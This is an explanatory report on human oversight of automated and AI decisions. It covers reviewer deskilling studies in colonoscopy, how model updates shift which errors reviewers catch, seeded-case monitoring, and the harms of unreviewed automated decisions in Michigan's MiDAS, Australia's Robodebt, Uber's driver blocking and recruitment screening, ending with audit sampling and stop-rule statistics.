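A reviewer who works with a model every day may become worse at judging cases without it. This would weaken the reviewer's check on the model and would matter even more when the model is unavailable.

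A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues brought this worry to wide attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's review (Zhou, 2025), describes its design. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and doctors then had the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction (795 procedures) and the three months after (648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

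The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

This was an observational study of two periods, so something other than the software may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists season and case mix among the possible explanations. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients had a colonoscopy without AI, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, but this difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change noticeably, but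 these were rare.

Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared among most of the doctors. Individual results are weak evidence of this because the doctors averaged only 34 procedures each in the second period, which is a small sample, as 40 seeded cases are.

Later studies have not reproduced the fall. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had the software. They tracked results with a cumulative sum, a running total that goes up or down after each procedure, so a lasting change appears as a bend in its graph. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same.

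The study took place at a single hospital, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the research team included developers of the software. Three more years of practice could also have hidden a loss of unaided skill. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), highlights another result, that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI. The letter attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a fault in assisted work rather than a loss of unaided skill, but a manager who watched only the adenoma detection rate would miss it.

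*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted the colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
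| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's result after removal differed significantly from its starting point. However, the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may exist only while doctors are using the software on other patients, as in Poland, and fade once the software is gone. That could reconcile their result with the Polish one, but it does not explain the Japanese result, because the software was in use next door throughout. A deployer should treat the fall in Poland as a reason to check for a similar fall among its own staff, not as an established effect of AI.

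People who learn the job with the model already in place may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The trial covered one short task, but it bears on a question left open in Allegheny County, whether call screeners hired after the tool arrived would correct it as well as their predecessors did.

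Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that no established remedy for deskilling exists. A deployer can at least measure it by withholding the model's output on a small random share of cases and scoring the decisions against a reference standard. These unaided cases also give reviewers practice. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes around 800 of them in each period, so the method can monitor a department but not an individual doctor.

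### After a model update

An update can reduce the model's errors but increase the number that reviewers miss. Suppose the old version makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Of these, 400 are copying mistakes, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 100 are misread rules, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers let through 80 of each, or 160 in total. The new version makes 300 errors, of which 50 are copying mistakes and 250 are misread rules. At the same catch rates, reviewers let through 10 copying mistakes and 200 misread rules, so 210 errors reach claimants.

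The provider would truthfully announce 40% fewer errors. The deployer can find the problem before release by running both versions on the same stored cases and reading those that only the old version got right. The new version's errors on these cases make good seeds because reviewers have had no reason to expect them. The deployer should also keep some of the old seeds, because otherwise a fall in scores might only mean that the test has become harder.

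After an update, the error rates shown on the review screen, the rule that decides which cases go to a person, and each reviewer's test result are also out of date, because they are based on the old version. The 26 of 40 from the old version can't simply be added to results from the new one. In the first few weeks, the deployer should increase blind second readings, compare overrides in each direction with the previous month's, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

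A smaller version of the same check is needed after a change to the screen or the staffing, because either can affect how many errors reviewers catch even if the model stays the same.

### What monitoring costs

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded claims. A seeded claim might have an odd reference number or no earlier correspondence, and colleagues will tell each other about it. Managers can check for this by comparing results on new seeds with results on reused ones. Recognising tests can also lead to mistakes in real cases. Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who learns that a bag contains no projected threat may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all, which is one reason airports still need covert tests.

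When a score affects pay or promotion, people also have an incentive to improve the score without improving their work. In the letter on the Japanese study, the example is the adenoma detection rate, which doctors can raise by finding tiny growths of doubtful importance. Using seeded results mainly for feedback weakens this incentive, though a deployer can't ignore a reviewer who repeatedly misses most errors.

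Unannounced tests are likely to be stressful for reviewers, especially if a single miss leads to a meeting with the manager. Reporting results over 100 cases is kinder and statistically sounder. Reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains seeded cases and what happens to the scores, but not which cases are seeded. The data protection and works council rules that limit review logs also apply to these scores.

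The rules on automated decisions may protect the reviewers too. If software suspends any reviewer who scores below the trigger and no manager considers the case, the suspension could be a solely automated decision with a significant effect on the reviewer. A manager who does consider it should let the reviewer see and dispute the missed cases, because the "known" answer to a seeded claim is sometimes wrong.

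## Decisions taken with no human in the loop, or only a nominal one

A deployer can remove the human reviewer from a decision, or keep one who signs without assessing the case. Either way, no one corrects the software's errors before they affect people. This has done great harm in two benefit systems. But reviewers can also make a good model's decisions worse, so the harm doesn't show that every decision needs one.

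### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a system that processed benefit claims and checked them for fraud. It applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees and a contractor coded, so it was far simpler than a machine-learning model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked when it ruled on *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit by people the agency had accused of fraud.

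MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 14 days to answer on paper or 10 days online. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. The software then sent a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to protest. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

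No examiner judged claimants' intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. A consultant had suggested that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency automated the fraud finding instead. It also introduced a questionnaire that left out the facts behind the accusation and did not warn claimants that not responding would count as fraud.

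Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and a year later it treated her failure to respond as fraud. It charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she deleted some of the agency's emails, which was careless but isn't evidence that she lied about her claim.

Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives separate results for cases with and without staff involvement.

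| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The reversal rate was about half as high when staff took part, but this doesn't prove that staff prevented errors, because the agency did not divide the cases at random. Staff could also apply the same logic trees as the software, so some of their involvement may have been nominal. In one plaintiff's file, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the finding. But in the log, changes that had taken only seconds were marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. The agency itself seems to have struggled to tell which cases a person had handled. Its count of them fell from roughly 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August, while the total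 number of cases rose.

A reversal rate of 44% is still terrible for decisions that involved a person. The main cause was a rule, used by both staff and software, that averaged wages over a whole quarter. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of reversals to this averaging. Under the rule, someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned money in March.

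Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the reversed cases may have been real fraud. The 85% error rate from the completed review is a better figure than the 93% that many accounts of MiDAS repeat. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% from an earlier review of only some cases.

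The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It believed that computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), so its first payments came more than ten years after the launch. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard.

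### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made a similar averaging error that affected many more people. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the government took a person's annual income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and declares no income. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight that she claimed benefits, and could calculate a debt even though she had reported everything accurately.

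The law required the actual income for each fortnight. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from years before, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. No official reviewed the income data before the debt went out. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the public inquiry's finding that debts based on wrong data "were issued with no review".

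At the peak of the Robodebt scheme in 2017, the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week. According to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party that campaigned against the scheme, the government claimed a total of A$1.7 billion in debts from 453,000 people. The government had expected to save A$1.5 billion, but according to the same page, the inquiry found that the scheme cost the government A$565 million overall, after refunds and other expenses. That figure excludes the further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay.

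The government was slow to correct the errors even though they were public. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court found the practice unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that made 57 recommendations, concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This seems right, but it is only part of the explanation. Averaging incomes was unlawful whoever did it, and officials instructed to do so would have produced the same wrong debts. But they would have worked more slowly, and an official who phoned an employer might have seen that the average was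 wrong.

### Uber's blocked drivers

The harm in Michigan and Australia came from wrong decisions. Under data protection law, a deployer can also be liable for making a decision without human involvement, even if the decision was right.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. It also blocked drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and made the block permanent if the ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

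The French regulator, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. To detect fraud, the software had to infer a driver's intentions, as MiDAS did with claimants. For example, it flagged some drivers for allegedly taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, but a driver might have taken a detour to avoid a closed road.

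Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to challenge decisions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it gives little indication of how many drivers lost income because the software suspected fraud.

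Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Drivers complained to the French regulator in 2020 and waited six years for a decision. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved.

### Recruiters who look only at the best scores

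An employer can automate most of its rejections even if a recruiter enters every decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the UK regulator's 2026 findings on recruitment, explains how employers did this without realising it. They typically asked managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose who would advance, but could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

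In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though successful candidates in the same process may get a proper human assessment.

The manager won't discover this problem from her own experience. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool marks 700 red, including 35 who would have done the job well. The manager interviews the green candidates, finds most of them suitable and concludes that the tool works. She never meets the 35, and they don't know they should have been green. Unflagged cases in fraud or cancer screening present the same difficulty, except that here the procedure sends every case to the reviewer and she skips most of them.

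The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person really takes part in the decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. Some employers have openly chosen automation. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells recruitment services, so it is not an ideal source for this figure, but the survey suggests that the practice is common.

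### Why the errors lasted

Human examiners make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one. If ten examiners handle 1,000 files each and one misunderstands a rule, the mistake affects up to 1,000 files, and a colleague may notice it. The same mistake affects all 10,000 files if a programmer builds it into the software that decides them, and it can look like correct policy because the results are consistent.

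The people affected then had to find the mistake, often without knowing what the accusation was based on. In Michigan, many claimants learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline for appealing had passed. In Australia, recipients needed records that ordinary people throw away. An agency that has to prove a debt may realise that its method is wrong when it cannot find a payslip, but if the recipient has to disprove the debt, the agency can interpret the missing payslip as a sign that the debt is real.

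Low appeal rates can therefore make a bad system look acceptable. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Claimants did not appeal the other 62,784, and more than two-thirds of those turned out to need reversing. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruling, lists the available stages of appeal as a redetermination by the agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeal to a commission and finally the state courts. The court held two agency supervisors immune from the remaining plaintiffs' claims, partly because these plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. An appeal procedure can thus protect officials from liability even when it leaves most errors uncorrected.

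Nobody inside the organisations had the job of looking for errors either. An examiner working through files may notice that many of the accused have the same explanation. When software closes the files overnight, nobody sees the pattern unless someone reads a sample of them. In Australia, people did notice, and the Royal Commission criticised the suppression of concerns. A deployer therefore also needs someone who can act on a warning.

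### When removing the reviewer can be right

One reason to remove a human reviewer is that, as the earlier evidence shows, a team can be less accurate than its model alone. Another is access, because requiring a specialist's review may leave people worse off if their only alternative to an automated test is no test.

Automatic screening for diabetic retinopathy is the best-established example. The disease damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness, which early treatment can usually prevent. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could diagnose it without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member in a doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year.

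*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the test behind the authorisation. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten ordinary medical practices and could analyse the results of 819. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience with retinal imaging and received four hours of training. An independent centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images that the software did not receive.

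The software's sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2), so it missed about one in eight people with the disease. Its specificity was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7). Both figures exceeded the goals the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, though the interval for sensitivity extends below its goal. The trial did not have clinicians read the same photographs, so it can't show whether they would have missed fewer cases.

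The lack of a human reviewer is easier to defend here than in Michigan. A specialist examines everyone the software flags, so a wrong flag leads only to an unnecessary appointment, whereas under MiDAS it led to a penalty. Wrongly clearing a patient is more serious, because no one will look again for a year. But the disease usually progresses slowly, which limits the harm if the patient returns for the next test.

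Automated screening can also reach people who would otherwise go unscreened. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an automated test at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the second. Although the automated test misses one case in eight, it finds far more disease than referral does when most patients don't attend the appointment.

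In January 2026 Utah announced a riskier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The software can renew about 190 common drugs, but only if a clinician has already prescribed them, and it cannot renew controlled substances such as opioids. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they take effect. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without prior approval.

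Starting with full review and removing it later is sensible, because the state sees how the software handles real requests while a physician can still stop a mistake. But even if physicians found no dangerous errors in the 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors for that class could be as high as 1.2%. The physicians might also overlook errors because they see the software's proposal first, and a rare drug interaction may not occur in the first 250 patients.

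Doctronic gave the state a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which its software's treatment plan matched the physicians' plan 99.2% of the time. This is weak support for the pilot, since treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe. Each drug class moves to the next stage separately, so the level of human review can differ between classes. Anyone citing the pilot as a precedent should ask the state which classes have passed the first stage and what the physicians changed.

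The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices built on generative AI grades devices by how autonomously they act and how serious the consequences of their output are. It also raises the possibility of competency assessment, presumably a test of whether the device can do its job, similar to the way clinicians qualify for theirs. Under such a scheme, software that drafts a note for a doctor would need less evidence than software that renews a heart drug prescription by itself.

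Grading systems by their autonomy and the consequences of their decisions would have correctly put MiDAS near the top of the scale. But a deployer should also ask how they would learn about an error. A patient who gets the wrong heart drug may become ill within days and call a doctor, while a job applicant who is wrongly rejected may never find out. The deployer therefore needs to check a hiring system more than a prescribing system, even if the prescribing system can do more harm.

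### What has to replace the reviewer

A deployer that removes the reviewer needs other ways to prevent and correct errors. Six measures cover most of what a good reviewer would have done.

| Measure | What it requires | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone evidence | A test on the deployer's own kind of cases, scored against independent answers | MiDAS could not assess intent |
| Narrow scope | A written list of cases the software may decide, with the rest going to a person | Robodebt averaged irregular incomes |
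| Notice | A statement that software decided, the facts it used and how to respond | Uber told drivers too little |
| Working appeal | A person who can reconsider the facts and change the decision | Robodebt's recipients had to find old payslips |
| Sampled audits | Regular checks of random decisions, including those nobody disputes | Recruiters barely looked at red candidates |
| Stop rule | A threshold fixed in advance and a person with the power to enforce it | Robodebt continued through three years of criticism |

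Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires controllers that make significant, solely automated decisions to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The EU's GDPR has similar requirements for automated decisions based on a contract or on consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people must receive an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must take that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

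Article 22C does not specify who has to prove what, or whether the decision takes effect while the person contests it. A deployer can settle both points in the person's favour by suspending repayment until the appeal ends and itself obtaining the payslips from the employer. If someone doesn't reply to a letter, it can pass the case to a staff member instead of treating silence as an admission. When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the deployer should reopen every case the rule affected, since most of those people will not appeal.

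Appeals also need enough staff. If a system sends 20,000 notices a week, 5% of recipients appeal and each appeal takes an hour of staff time, the deployer needs 1,000 hours of work a week, or about 29 full-time employees. A business case that includes the savings from removing reviewers should also include the cost of these employees.

Audits of randomly sampled decisions include cases that nobody appealed. A deployer that checks 300 random cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because if 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The 95% upper limit on the error rate after an audit that finds no errors is about 3 divided by the number of cases. One error in the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

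An error rate below 1% may still be too high. At 20,000 notices a week, it could mean up to 200 wrong ones. An audit of 3,000 cases that found no errors would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%.

The deployer also has to sample the decisions that can hurt people. If one decision in ten is a refusal, 300 random decisions include only about 30 refusals. If the auditors find no errors in those 30, the upper limit on the error rate for refusals is still about 9.5%. It is better to sample 300 refusals. These limits hold only if the auditors recognise every error. If they catch 70%, a clean audit of 300 cases gives a limit of about 1.4%.

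Auditors who check decisions against the software's own rules may find nothing wrong. In Michigan, they would have confirmed that MiDAS had followed its logic trees. Auditors who asked what evidence there was of intent would have needed only a few files to see the problem, because the agency later reversed 85% of the computer-made findings.

A stop rule specifies which audit results require the system to be stopped. For example, an office could check 100 random refusals a week and stop the system if five or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, the office has about a 16% chance of stopping the system needlessly at least once in a year. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the office has a 98% chance of stopping the system in the first week. An increase to 5% is harder to detect, and the chance of stopping is 56% in the first week and 96% within four weeks.

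The stop rule should name the person who stops the system and specify what happens to the decisions it has already made. Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept taking money from one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. She later settled with the agency and admitted the fraud, but other people with findings from the same software faced collection too. A stop rule for a benefits system should therefore suspend collection as well as new decisions, and reopen the cases decided since the last clean audit.
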